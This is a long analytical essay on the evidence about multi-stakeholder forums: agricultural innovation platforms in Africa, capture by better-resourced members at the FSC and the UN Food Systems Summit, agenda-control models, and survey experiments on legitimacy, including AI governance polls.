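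One of the four researchers behind the Lake Kivu estimates worked for FARA, which ran the programme. They disclose this and report the unfavourable results. Their article concludes that platforms reduce poverty on average, but Pamuk's doctoral dissertation, *Innovation systems, saving, trust and economic development in Africa* (2014), calls the average effects on poverty and technology "mixed", which fits the table of platforms better.

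### Who benefited

If local elites had taken over the platforms, better-off households should have gained more than their neighbours. Pamuk and colleagues therefore tested whether a platform's effect varied with education, years of farming experience, or borrowing from formal or informal lenders. They found no significant difference by any of these measures and concluded that villagers shared the benefits.

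The test is weaker than that conclusion suggests. Because the leaders gave one poverty figure per village, the researchers could compare villages with more and fewer educated households, but not educated and uneducated households within a village. The food score did allow a comparison between households, but the average gain in food was small, so there was little to divide between them. Some estimates were also extremely imprecise. Only about one household in 20 had a formal loan, and even an estimated difference of 69 points between villages where everyone had one and villages where nobody did was not statistically significant.

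Education and credit may also be the wrong way to identify an elite. The chairmen and model farmers on the Ethiopian platforms got their seats through their standing with officials, which a survey of schooling and loans could miss. Nor can we tell who made the decisions from how the benefits were distributed, because an official might impose a plan that benefits everyone equally.

In *Determinants of Participation in Innovation Platforms and Its Sustainability*, Adekunle, Ayanwale and Kehinde (2023) studied the programme's platforms in Nigeria and Niger. They found that gender, age, household assets and access to extension advice helped predict whether farmers joined and whether they kept participating. The farmers on a platform are therefore not a random sample of their village, which is another reason to measure results across whole villages, as the Lake Kivu surveys did.

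### Which practices spread

If platforms reduced poverty, they presumably did so by changing what farmers did. Pamuk and colleagues found no robust average increase in any of the 20 farming practices they examined, from terracing and mulching to fertiliser and improved storage. Relative to control villages, the share of households using animal manure fell by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the share drying crops after harvest fell by 9 to 11. Platform villages also showed no average improvement in how farmers sold their produce, in rules on land use, or in shared resources such as wells.

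Pamuk and colleagues argue that this is to be expected if each platform chooses its own practices. When one platform promotes mulching and another promotes storage, neither practice rises much across the region. Their estimates do vary by platform. In Bubare, for example, conservation farming increased while the use of plant spacing and organic pesticides declined. In Bweremana, mulching and row planting increased while manure use declined.

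Differences like these could also arise by chance. With 20 practices and 12 platforms there are 240 combinations, and about 12 of them would pass the usual 5% test even if no platform had any effect. Telling local choice from chance requires checking whether the solutions each platform agreed on, and not other practices, spread in its villages. The Lake Kivu article instead treats what households adopted as a sign of what their platform had prioritised. It therefore supplies only the last of the four records in the before-and-after comparison, what people did. Pamuk and colleagues also acknowledge that some members might have promoted a particular innovation before the others had agreed on the problem.

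The results for farming practice were somewhat better across all three regions. Pamuk, Bulte and Adekunle (2014) found in *Do decentralized innovation systems promote agricultural technology adoption?* that platforms increased the adoption of crop management practices at all the research sites. They found no significant effect in any other category of innovation, even though the platforms' priorities differed considerably. Grouping related practices may have revealed a gain too small to detect one practice at a time.

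Crop management suits field trials, so researchers' preferences may explain this pattern, as they may in the Ethiopian highlands and in Humidtropics. Another possible explanation is that a farmer can change plant spacing in one season, while a new market or land rule requires other people's agreement.

In the four Lake Kivu platforms where poverty fell most, however, the main changes were in areas other than crop management. Chahi and Kituva gained better access to markets, Bufundi adopted new land regulations, and Mudende improved access to village resources. Two of the four also made technical changes, such as pest control after harvest in Chahi. So the practices that spread most reliably across Africa were not those most closely associated with lower poverty around Lake Kivu. Four cases can't establish a cause, and copying a platform's technologies may not reproduce its results. Bweremana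 took up the same technologies as Kituva, but its poverty rate did not fall.

### Whether following the participatory design helped

The programme gave every selected village a platform, but not every platform worked as intended. The poverty estimates measure the average effect of receiving a platform, however well it worked. If some platforms were participatory only in name, the estimates could understate the effect of platforms run as designed.

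Pamuk and Van Rijn (2018), in *The Impact of Innovation Platform Diversity in Agricultural Network Formation*, studied 32 platforms and 1,200 households, and rated how closely each platform had followed the programme's principles. Platforms that followed them more closely were better at building networks between farmers in the same village. Platforms with more active members did better at spreading technology, while those with many different kinds of stakeholder did worse. Pamuk's dissertation adds that, other things being equal, platforms that were better at developing people's skills in the field were more successful.

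The finding about variety challenges the case for wide membership and fits the warning of Kruuse and colleagues about conflicting interests. But a platform with traders, bankers and officials may spend its time on prices and credit, and so promote fewer farming techniques without being any less useful. Also, nobody assigned members to platforms at random. Organisers may have invited more kinds of people where the problems were already harder, and early success may have attracted active members.

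### Reviews of successful cases

Much of the other evidence consists of case studies, usually written by people who worked on the platforms. Schut and colleagues tried to learn from the best of these in their review of mature platforms. In December 2014 they issued an open call online for cases, encouraging submissions with proven results. They received 28 abstracts, chose 12, and invited the lead authors to a writing workshop in Nairobi, then scored the finished studies and kept eight. The book of the cases, *Innovation Platforms for Agricultural Development*, describes the process as a competition.

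Some of the eight reported reaching many households. WeRATE, a network of charities in western Kenya, tested a blend of fertiliser and soil bacteria for soybeans and spread its results to 37,000 households, with a reported adoption rate of 64% over four years. A Nicaraguan platform trained representatives of 77 producers' organisations and reached 19,347 households through them, but its members complained that they could not influence the content of the training. The number of households reached does not show how many became better off.

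Choosing cases because they succeeded makes it hard to learn why they did. If 80 of 100 platforms have a full-time facilitator, and a quarter of all platforms succeed whether or not they have one, there will be about 25 successes, about 20 of them with facilitators. A reviewer who reads only about the successes will see a facilitator in four out of five and may conclude that facilitators caused the success, even though facilitators were just as common among the failures, which nobody submitted.

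Schut and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They created a category for failed platforms and encouraged people to enter it, but nobody did, which they attribute partly to donor pressure to prove a positive impact. Their scoring narrowed the selection further, since a fifth of the marks for the finished studies went to clear argument and good English. The platforms from Diga, Jeldu and Fogera were among the eight, as an example of successful work against soil erosion, but the review does not mention that farmers there had ranked other problems higher.

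The MilkIT dairy project ran platforms in India and Tanzania, and the Indian one, which had a full-time facilitator, achieved more tangible results. This comparison is better evidence for facilitation than a list of successes because it includes a weaker case, although the two countries differ in many other ways.

The selection makes the review's negative finding more persuasive, however. Schut and colleagues found "pockets" of success, but innovations rarely spread beyond the area or group for which the platform was created. If platforms picked for their achievements seldom managed this, ordinary ones probably do so less often. Schut and colleagues conclude that platforms are good at developing and testing solutions with a small group of committed people, but need other organisations with existing networks to reach thousands of farmers.

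### Costs and survival

Platforms require meetings, transport, training and usually a paid facilitator, so even if they work better than extension, they might not be worth the money. The scientific council that advised CGIAR had wanted the Challenge Programme to compare the two with equal resources. In a commentary published with the review by Lynam and colleagues, the council's successor found little discussion of cost-effectiveness and asked for a full account of what it takes to run a platform. Pamuk and colleagues also left comparing costs and benefits to later work, so their estimates do not show which approach reduces poverty more per dollar. If a platform costs three times as much per village as an extension project, spending the money on three extension projects might do more good, or it might do nothing, given how little extension seems to have achieved there.

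Later reviews did not fill the gap. Schut and colleagues found no evidence in their eight cases that platforms were the most cost-effective way to reach large numbers of people, and they saw little urgency among researchers or practitioners to measure cost-effectiveness. *Innovation Platforms in Agricultural Research for Development* notes that there is much advice on how to run a platform, but few studies that help a funder judge beforehand whether one is suitable and how much money and staff it would need.

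There is equally little evidence about what happens when funding ends. The council complained in its commentary that the Challenge Programme's managers had given little thought to the end of their funding, and warned of an abrupt closure. Pamuk and colleagues expected another round of data in 2014, which could have shown whether the early gains lasted, but their estimates stop in 2010.

One platform, Bubare in the Lake Kivu study, has a longer history. It appears to be Bubaare in Uganda, a cooperative that is one of the cases in FARA's *Integrated Agricultural Research for Development* (2019). In 2010 it was estimated to have reduced poverty by six points, an effect statistically no different from zero. It had started by helping farmers process and sell sorghum, and according to Schut and colleagues it later registered as a cooperative to trade legally. Registration helped its members obtain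 official quality certificates and sell in the capital, Kampala. Membership grew from 32 farmer groups to 1,121, and each farmer's annual sorghum supply rose from 500 to 2,000 kilograms.

A survey after two years may have been too early to detect this. But nobody has compared Bubaare's later growth with that of similar places, and Bubaare is one of the eight cases that Schut and colleagues selected for their success. It also survived by becoming a business, with its former research partners as advisers. A forum with nothing to sell would need another way to pay for its meetings.

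## How do better-resourced members gain control, and which remedies have worked?

A forum without its own income depends on others to pay for its meetings, and whoever pays can often choose who attends. Rich or well-staffed members can also write the first draft, supply the experts, outlast everyone else in meetings, veto proposals or threaten to leave. They can do all this without bad faith, since a company that sends a specialist to every meeting for three years may simply be taking the forum seriously.

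The broadest evidence comes from MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), which reviewed 40 international initiatives that set voluntary standards for companies on subjects from palm oil to online freedom of expression. It concludes that these initiatives help people learn and build trust, but entrench corporate power and fail to protect people from abuse.

Their evidence about rules and membership is stronger than their evidence about results. They read more than 1,500 pages of procedures and interviewed hundreds of people. But only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were meant to protect in the previous five years, and the lack of measurement doesn't prove that the others failed. The research began in 2010 at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. The clinic later published a reply, *Rethinking MSIs*, with "not so fast" in its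 title as the response to whether such initiatives should be abandoned.

### Choosing the members

Among the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98% had both industry and civil society members. Only 13% had members from the affected population, such as farm workers or people living near a mine, and none gave them a majority. In the Ethiopian districts, officials picked the farmers' representatives. The convener of a global forum can similarly pick a group's representatives by deciding whom to invite.

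The dispute over the 2021 UN Food Systems Summit was largely about invitations. The UN's food agency had organised earlier food summits after member states proposed them. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2021) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres announced this one himself in October 2019, four months after his office signed a partnership with the World Economic Forum, whose corporate partners include Nestlé and Coca-Cola. He chose Agnes Kalibata, president of the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa, as his special envoy. The Gates and Rockefeller foundations had set up the alliance to promote commercial seed and fertiliser.

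Canfield, Anderson and McMichael (2021), in *UN Food Systems Summit 2021*, object that Guterres consulted neither civil society nor the UN's own Committee on World Food Security before the appointment. They add that the organisers bypassed groups that choose their own representatives. For example, the organisers invited one member of an independent expert panel to lead a work stream without explaining the job, and wanted an answer within hours. The summit was estimated to cost more than $20 million, but Canfield and colleagues could not find out who was paying. By September its website named three UN agencies as the initial funders but did not list the countries that had contributed since. An opinion article in the medical journal The BMJ, *UN food systems summit leaders must not remain silent* (2021), criticised weak rules on dealing with companies and noted that a preparatory meeting had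 included representatives of the food, alcohol and tobacco industries.

Kalibata (2021) replied that farmer and civil society organisations made up about a third of the groups leading the summit's five work streams, and that no agribusiness led one. "Everyone has a seat at the table," she wrote. Canfield and colleagues themselves report that people from non-governmental organisations chaired or vice-chaired most of the streams. The makeup of the leadership therefore supports the organisers more than the phrase "corporate capture" suggests.

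However, a seat can look more influential than it is. In a March 2021 letter, Kalibata described Michael Fakhri, the UN special rapporteur on the right to food, as having led the summit's human rights work since the previous summer. According to Carbon Brief's summary of his report, Fakhri said that the summit had no separate human rights team until June 2021 and that nobody consulted him about leading it.

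One remedy is to let each group choose its own representatives. The Committee on World Food Security, a UN body of member states, adopted this approach in 2009, after rising food prices caused riots in 30 countries. Companies organise themselves in a Private Sector Mechanism, while small farmers, Indigenous peoples, fishers, farm workers and seven other constituencies have a separate Civil Society and Indigenous Peoples' Mechanism. Both mechanisms help to set the committee's agenda and negotiate its recommendations, though only states can vote. The arrangement also lets weaker groups, such as herders and landless workers, settle their differences among themselves before they face companies and governments.

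After the reform, the committee agreed on voluntary guidelines for land tenure and gave more attention to agroecology, farming that relies more on ecological processes and less on bought chemicals. Canfield and colleagues attribute the interest in agroecology partly to civil society and partly to a growing consensus that industrial farming had failed. They do not separate the two influences, which would require comparing the mechanism's first demands with the committee's final texts.

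Self-selection also does not settle who represents whom within a group. Organisations in the civil society mechanism have an estimated 380 million members in total, and a landless labourer may know as little about the mechanism's delegates as the Ethiopian farmers knew about theirs.

### Paying people to attend

Forums that are open to everyone still favour organisations that can spare staff to attend. In Carnegie Council's *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI* (2021), the policy researcher Nanjira Sambuli counts around 600 voluntary schemes for governing technology. She writes that working out which ones to join can be a full-time job. The civil society groups that attend are usually large international ones with offices in capital cities, and the companies are usually big technology firms.

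Holding meetings online saves on travel but doesn't remove better-resourced members' advantage. The Food Systems Summit went virtual during the pandemic, and Fakhri reported complaints that its discussions favoured the best-equipped participants, especially companies. Viewers of the summit itself had few ways to intervene, and the translation had technical faults.

Forums could pay poorer members for their time, but Sambuli warns that governments and charities are unlikely to depart far from the interests of a company that funds their participation. A forum may therefore appear diverse while several of its members promote the same interests. A pooled fund that no single member controls would reduce this risk. Nobody appears to have measured whether paid participation changes what a forum decides. The closest evidence is discouraging, since research institutes spent most of the money in the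 Humidtropics platforms' own funds.

Wider participation also achieves little if nobody uses what people contribute. More than 100,000 people joined preparatory discussions for the Food Systems Summit. The organisers published a 44-page manual on running them, but when Canfield and colleagues examined the website, it did not explain how the results would be sorted or would influence the summit. A later report analysed recurring themes in 447 of the discussions, so somebody read those results, but this does not show that they changed anything.

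### Writing the first draft

Whoever writes the draft can get much of what they want even when most members want something else. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that puts a single budget to a vote. Voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, the result is a fallback that the board doesn't control, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

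The same reasoning applies to a forum writing a rule. Let 0 stand for no restriction and 1 for the strictest possible rule. The existing rule, or status quo, is at 0.2. The median member wants 0.5, with as many members preferring a stricter rule than that as a laxer one. The drafter wants 0.9.

Suppose that each member votes for whichever is closer to their own ideal, the draft or the status quo, and accepts the draft in a tie. The median member is 0.3 away from the status quo, and so will accept a draft up to 0.3 away on the other side. In general, if *q* is the status quo and *m* is a member's ideal above it, the strictest draft that the member accepts is

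2*m* − *q* = 2(0.5) − 0.2 = 0.8

Everyone who wants a stricter rule than the median member will also accept 0.8, and together with the median member they form a majority. The drafter, who wants 0.9, therefore proposes 0.8 and gets it, although a majority would have preferred 0.5.

If all members must agree, the outcome depends on the member who wants the least change. If that member's ideal is 0.25 and the starting point is 0.2, the strictest draft that can pass is 2(0.25) − 0.2 = 0.3. The next table gives the results for other starting points.

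| Status quo | Strictest draft a majority accepts | What a drafter who wants 0.9 gets by majority | Strictest draft that everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.0** | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| **0.1** | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| **0.2** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| **0.4** | 0.6 | 0.6 | No change |

The worse the status quo is for voters, the more the drafter can extract. Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with Oregon, where a school board could spend a certain sum, based on the district's 1916 spending, without asking voters. In many districts that sum was zero, so voters who rejected the board's budget risked having no school budget at all. The model predicts that, other things being equal, these districts would spend more than districts with a large 1916 base. Romer and Rosenthal were still developing a test of this prediction when they published.

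A drafter can also use the first draft to keep a rule weak. For example, a company that writes the draft may want 0.3 when the current level is 0.2 and the median member wants 0.5. The company proposes 0.3, and the median member votes for it because it is better than 0.2. The minutes record majority support, and the before-and-after comparison shows no shift because the first agenda and the output are both 0.3. A drafter who is content with 0.2 doesn't need to propose anything.

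These results assume that there is one vote with no amendments, that everyone votes, and that members don't trade support across questions. They also assume that the drafter knows what everyone wants, and that each member has a single ideal point and likes a rule less the further it is from that point. The figures here also assume that members dislike a rule 0.1 too strict exactly as much as one 0.1 too lax. Romer and Rosenthal's general results don't require this last assumption.

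Amendments matter most because if any member can propose an alternative, somebody will propose 0.5, which defeats 0.8 and every other option by majority vote. Repeated meetings may also weaken the drafter, because members can reject a poor draft and wait for a better one if they have the resources to keep attending. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) reports that control of the agenda alone appeared to be enough to control the decision in some circumstances. The paper grew out of its researchers' involvement in a real committee decision, and they did not yet know how widely the result held.

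The obvious remedy is to let members write the drafts, as the Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) does. The FSC sets standards for timber and paper products that carry its label. Its members belong to an environmental, social or economic chamber and can propose motions to a general assembly, which gives an individual a real chance of setting the agenda. Under the rules in FSC (2021), a motion's proposer and seconders had to include at least one member from each chamber. In 2025, for example, the assembly approved a biologist's motion on logging in intact forests by a large majority, according to Utrecht University's *Motion by Utrecht biologist Joeri Zwerts on logging in primary forests*.

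But the order in which motions are considered also matters. In 2017 the assembly took the top remaining priority of each chamber in turn, according to FSC's *Report on Result of Motions voted on at the 2017 General Assembly* (2017). FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025) replaced this rotation for policy motions with a survey in which every member's answer counted equally, regardless of chamber size. A chamber with many members could therefore get its preferred motions considered first, even though the three chambers have equal weight in the final vote. Motions that the assembly did not reach lapsed.

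The 2025 rules also let members amend at most three motions during the assembly, one chosen by each chamber, and each amendment needed the signatures of ten members from every chamber. The FSC said this was to prevent delay. But on all other motions, members had to choose between a fixed text and the status quo, as in Romer and Rosenthal's model. No one seems to have measured whether the new system changed which motions passed.

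### Supplying the expertise

Experts can narrow a forum's options before anyone drafts a rule. The Food Systems Summit's scientific group consisted of 20 natural scientists and nine economists. Fakhri pointed out that it had no other social scientists.

One of the group's background papers classed health, ecological and energy systems as "neighboring systems", not as parts of the food system. Canfield and colleagues contrast this with agroecology, which includes all three. The classification matters because a proposal to raise yields with more fertiliser looks better if the resulting river pollution is counted outside the food system.

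Canfield and colleagues could not establish how the organisers selected the group. This is evidence of an opaque process and a narrow range of disciplines. It does not show that companies chose the scientists or influenced what they wrote.

The Committee on World Food Security offers a partial remedy. It has its own expert panel, with published procedures and open calls for candidates, and the panel consults governments, farmers' unions, communities and companies when it writes its reports. In 2019 the panel published a favourable report on agroecology, a subject the summit's discussion paper on production hardly mentioned. This difference suggests that how a forum selects its experts affects the advice it receives, though the two bodies also had different conveners and tasks. No one has shown that the panel's broader procedure led governments to adopt different policies. In May 2021 members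 of the panel's steering committee complained that the summit had not drawn on their work.

### Outlasting the others

Long procedures favour members with staff to follow them. MSI Integrity found that companies or governments opposed to a reform could delay it while charities used up their staff time and money. Several charities had left initiatives partly because of the resources that participation required.

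The Committee on World Food Security had a similar problem despite its careful approach to representation. Canfield and colleagues report that powerful governments slowed its policy work and cut its programme, then criticised it for being slow. These governments also declined to use its meetings to respond substantively to COVID-19, in anticipation of the Food Systems Summit. Giving farmers a voice through the civil society mechanism couldn't make governments use the committee.

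Some long disputes are harder to interpret. In 2014 FSC members adopted a motion requiring certified companies to set aside 80% of the intact forest landscapes in their logging areas. *FSC GA* (2025), by the tropical timber trade association ATIBT, describes the results as untenable because some companies would have had to protect more than half of their land. In 2025 members passed Zwerts's motion to move away from fixed thresholds. The timber industry may have worn down its opponents over those 11 years, or experience with the rule may have changed their minds. The result of the vote doesn't show which happened, although the motion could not have passed without majorities in the environmental and social chambers.

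Delay can continue after a vote. In 2017 members passed a motion to investigate threats to the integrity of FSC certification, partly because loggers choose and pay the firms that inspect them. According to Earthsight's *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, an FSC-commissioned report acknowledged the danger and recommended more research. In 2021 the FSC cited higher costs and a fear that few companies would adopt an alternative, and the discussion ended without a solution. Earthsight is a campaign group that has long criticized the FSC. If its account is right, the motion had not changed how inspectors are paid.

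An independent facilitator might limit delay by setting deadlines, drawing out quiet members and refusing to reopen settled points. Even a good one cannot give a charity with two employees the same capacity to keep taking part as a company with a whole department. The evidence for facilitation is also thin. The comparison of dairy platforms in India and Tanzania favoured it, but measured achievements, not who controlled the platforms. In Ethiopia, project staff trained the platforms' facilitators, showed videos of residents' views at meetings, and used role-playing games to show members how their work affected others. Tucker and colleagues also recommend subgroups for women and other overlooked people, and meetings in places that officials don't own. They expected some of these measures to take effect over the following years, and had no measurements of those effects when they wrote.

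### Vetoing under consensus rules

In practice, consensus protects members who prefer the status quo, even though it also prevents weak members from being overruled. As MSI Integrity points out, a company can block stronger rules just by withholding its agreement, so a charity that wants them must win companies over. In the worked example, requiring unanimity reduced the strictest possible rule from 0.8 to 0.3.

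The FSC's chamber system is a compromise between majority rule and unanimity. According to FSC UK's *Global Governance & Staff*, each chamber holds a third of the vote, divided equally between members from the global North and South. A motion needs a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of the vote overall. No individual can block a motion, but slightly more than half of one chamber, or about a sixth of the total vote, can.

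In the model, suppose the status quo is again 0.2 and the median members of the three chambers want 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7. The first chamber accepts nothing stricter than 2(0.3) − 0.2 = 0.4, so that is the limit, even though the other two would go much further. This improves on the 0.3 that unanimity allowed but is well short of what most members want.

At the 2022 assembly in Bali, Earthsight recorded these results:

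| Motion | Overall vote in favour | Environmental chamber | Economic chamber | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trace certified wood through the supply chain** | 74% | 90% for | 54% against | Failed |
| **Require firms that advertise a certificate to handle some certified wood** | 69% | 93% for | 74% against | Failed |
| **Change the culture at FSC headquarters** | 52% | Approved | 71% against | Failed |
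| **Expel members who denigrate the FSC** | Not given | Rejected | 73% for | Failed |
| **Certify some plantations that replaced natural forest between 1994 and 2020** | Large majority | 90% for | Approved | Passed |

The first two motions won more than two-thirds of the overall vote and failed only because the economic chamber blocked them. The members who blocked the traceability motion held about 18% of the total vote. Earthsight describes the defeat of the motion on headquarters culture as another veto by the economic chamber, but that motion won only 52% of the vote and would have fallen short of two-thirds anyway.

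The same rule protected the critics of industry. Most of the economic chamber wanted to make it easier to expel members who denigrated the organisation, but the other two chambers stopped them. FSC's *Motions Outcome* confirms that this motion and the two on certified wood failed. The pulp and paper industry got a change on plantations that it had sought for years, but it needed the environmental chamber's consent and received 90% of that chamber's votes. FSC (2023) reports that 14 motions passed at the assembly, so the chambers do not prevent all change.

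Giving each chamber a veto has the clearest evidence of an effect among the remedies for unequal power, because the votes show which chamber blocked which proposals. A veto prevents any chamber from imposing a rule on the others, but it favors chambers that prefer the status quo, since they can win by voting no.

The FSC's chamber system is also hard to change from within, because people who want a chamber of their own must first win majorities in the three that already exist. In 2025 members considered adding a fourth chamber for Indigenous peoples and adjusting the weight of individual and organisational votes. Interholco's *FSC General Assembly adopts motion to update intact forest landscape conservation* (2025), an account by a timber company, reports that neither proposal passed. Members expressed strong support for Indigenous rights but worried that a new chamber would make the system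 too complex.

### Threatening to leave

A threat to leave works only when the forum needs the member. In 2002 the World Bank began an international assessment of agricultural science and technology. Canfield and colleagues write that company participants walked out when they could not dictate its conclusions on pesticides and genetically modified crops. The companies gave up their influence over the text by leaving, and the assessment continued without them, concluding that "business as usual is not an option".

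A voluntary standard, however, restrains only the companies that accept it. MSI Integrity found that in the worst cases, members accused of abuses withdrew to avoid having to remedy them. A forum that expects this may soften its rules in advance, in which case its minutes will not record any threat to withdraw. Sambuli describes a related tactic, in which powerful governments and companies use an open forum only for discussion and make the real decisions somewhere more exclusive, such as Davos.

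The summit's organisers and supporters answered those who wanted companies kept at a distance by arguing that companies produce much of the world's food and must take part if they are to change how they do it. The Futures Centre reports that Kalibata rejected the charge of corporate capture and called private firms the "elephant in the room". Welsh (2021), a company president at the nutrition group DSM, made the case for including companies in *Transforming Global Food Systems Equitably & Sustainably Requires the Private Sector*. He listed the group's targets for 2030, which included helping at least 500,000 small farmers earn a sustainable living, and asked the critics what they were committed to do. Lawrence Haddad of the Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition said at a later session, recorded by the UN Food Systems Coordination Hub, that he wanted to work with companies but monitor all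 their actions, not only their public commitments.

This is a good argument for including companies, but a weaker one for letting them help choose the experts or the agenda, since a company can change its own conduct without doing either. MSI Integrity accepts that forums can achieve good results when companies sincerely want to change, but found that forums could do little once that goodwill broke down. The summit created few obligations to withdraw from. About 150 countries announced commitments, but none were legally binding, many had no deadline, and the meeting itself involved no negotiations.

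Making it less attractive to leave can weaken the threat. If a government announces that it will impose a rule of 0.6 should the forum fail to agree, the member whose ideal is 0.25 can no longer keep the rule at 0.2 by walking out. Under unanimity, members who want 0.6 or more can block anything laxer, so the veto now favors them. MSI Integrity recommends public regulation alongside voluntary initiatives, and points to schemes designed by workers in which companies sign legally enforceable terms. It found that none of the initiatives it reviewed had adopted such contracts.

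Charities and farmers' groups can leave too, and the forum then loses mainly legitimacy. Many of the environmental groups that helped found the FSC have left it, according to Earthsight. MSI Integrity warns that such departures let companies dominate what remains. Before the Food Systems Summit, 550 organisations signed a letter calling for it to be reconsidered, and more than 600 groups and individuals boycotted it on the opening day. Kalibata called those who stayed away "self-excluding".

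The civil society mechanism's public protest won the Committee on World Food Security a place on the summit's advisory group in November 2020. The organisers had originally included only the committee's chair, as one of more than 100 "champions". The committee was one of about 30 members of the advisory group, and the organisers never made it a co-host.

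## Does taking part make people accept a forum's decisions?

A boycott like the one at the Food Systems Summit hurts a forum only if outsiders care who is absent. Researchers can test whether they do with survey experiments, which randomly assign people to read different descriptions of the same body or decision and then compare their answers. Because assignment is random, a clear gap between the groups' average answers shows the effect of the description.

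### Adding and removing civil society

In *Effects of civil society involvement on popular legitimacy of global environmental governance*, Bernauer and Gampfer (2013) used this method on UN climate negotiations. They recruited a large international sample through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Civil society was already well established in the real talks. In 2011, 70% of national delegations included people from civil society organisations, among which Bernauer and Gampfer counted research institutions and business associations.

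In the first experiment, participants filled five seats on their country's delegation, and most gave government and civil society two or three seats each. In the second, participants rated either a delegation of officials only or one that also included an environmental group, a scientific institution and a business association. Gampfer reports that both delegations got almost the same ratings for transparency, representation and likely effectiveness, although participants somewhat distrusted the business representatives.

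In the third experiment, participants rated one of these delegations, learned that civil society would lose or gain its seats from the following year, and then rated the negotiations again. Ratings fell sharply when civil society lost its seats and rose substantially when it gained them.

People therefore seem to mind when a group is removed from a forum, but not to miss one they never saw there. If so, a boycott by campaigners would do more damage to a forum that used to include them than to a new one that never did. But participants who answer the same questions before and after a single change may also guess that the researchers expect a different answer.

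### The effect of a favourable sentence

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) used more representative samples, totalling about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Some respondents read one favourable sentence about the UN or the International Monetary Fund (IMF), for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public, while a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated their confidence in the organisation from 0 to 10. The table gives the average gain in confidence over the control group for each kind of sentence.

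| | Democratic | Technocratic | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **How the organisation works** | Public meetings: +0.425 | Efficient decisions: +0.460 | Equal say in decisions: +0.256 |
| **What it achieves** | More democracy within countries: +0.528 | Problems solved: +0.368 | Benefits shared equally: +0.383 |

All six effects are statistically significant but modest. The largest is about the size of the gap in the control group between confidence in the UN Security Council and in the IMF. None of the sentences mentioned companies or charities taking part. The closest was the sentence about an equal say, which had the smallest effect. When Dellmuth and colleagues looked at climate change alone, no sentence made a significant difference, though the smaller samples made effects harder to detect.

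They argue that the experiment understates real effects, because people normally hear about an organisation many times. But the effect of a single sentence might fade within days, and the survey measured confidence straight after people read it.

### Balanced and unbalanced hearings

The effects were larger when respondents learned exactly who had been left out. Rasmussen and Reher (2022), in *(Inequality in) Interest Group Involvement and the Legitimacy of Policy Making*, surveyed 9,357 people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents read about a parliament that had voted on tax cuts for makers of hybrid cars or on limits to sugar in drinks. The descriptions varied at random in who had given evidence, what parliament decided and whose wishes the decision matched. They then rated, on a five-point scale, whether the process was fair and democratic and had considered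 all relevant views.

| Who gave evidence | Perceived legitimacy, compared with equal numbers |
|---|---|
| **More environmental or consumer groups than businesses** | −0.33 |
| **More businesses than environmental or consumer groups** | −0.49 |
| **Neither** | Almost −1 |

A hearing dominated by business still scored about half a point higher than no hearing. A convener who invites mostly companies would therefore keep roughly half the benefit of a balanced panel, even if the public knows about the imbalance.

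When one side was under-represented, a decision that matched its wishes generally did not make up for the imbalance. Ratings fell further when businesses dominated and also got their way at the other side's expense. So people pay some attention to results, but they also treat the number of seats as important in itself.

These effects are on approval of the process, which is easier to win than approval of the decision. In a Belgian experiment on environmental regulation, reported in *Stakeholder consultations and the legitimacy of regulatory decision‐making*, Beyers and Arras (2020) found that consulting different types of stakeholder made people more willing to accept the procedure. It had no direct effect on whether they accepted the outcome. But among people who disliked government regulation, whom a regulator most needs to persuade, those who considered the procedure legitimate were more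 willing to accept the decision.

In *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, Arnesen reports two experiments with the general population in which people found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Having influence over the decision generally made no difference to how acceptable they found it. A forum may therefore be popular only because its members liked the result.

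### Experiments on AI governance

No published experiment appears to have varied who sits in an AI forum and then measured whether the public accepts its decisions. In the closest large experiment, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing or war. The proposals varied in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international.

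In the experiment, the purpose of the rules mattered more to people than who wrote them. People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than those aimed at innovation. Their preference for governments over firms as rule-writers was about a quarter as large. Brazilians slightly preferred firms, while Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. However, no proposal had governments, firms and civil society writing rules together, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would prefer a multi-stakeholder forum's rules to rules written by governments or by firms.

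*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a 2025 survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to manage and operate increasingly capable AI systems. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who picked an arrangement, more than half chose a multinational or public-private partnership. This suggests that Americans like the idea of shared control, but the survey did not specify who would belong to the partnership or what it could decide.

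Answers to such questions also depend on wording. *Lost in Translation* (2025) cites polling in which people preferred to have the companies developing AI regulate it, yet only 21% trusted technology companies to regulate themselves.

### The public, the participants and the people affected

All of these respondents were judging from outside. People who take part know more about a process, and may also become attached to it.

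*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) tested a method for collecting people's values to guide an AI model. Participants mostly felt that their contributions had been placed appropriately in the result, and they rated the method above an earlier one based on online voting. But the method's designers measured these reactions themselves, and they did not ask whether the right people had been consulted or what the wider public thought of an AI model trained on the result.

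*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) compared several ways of running a group decision. Participants who could neither express their views nor see how the group's input was combined described the process as hollow and trusted it least. Some participants in other versions trusted the process because it looked like ordinary majority voting. One judged it by its results, saying "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy."

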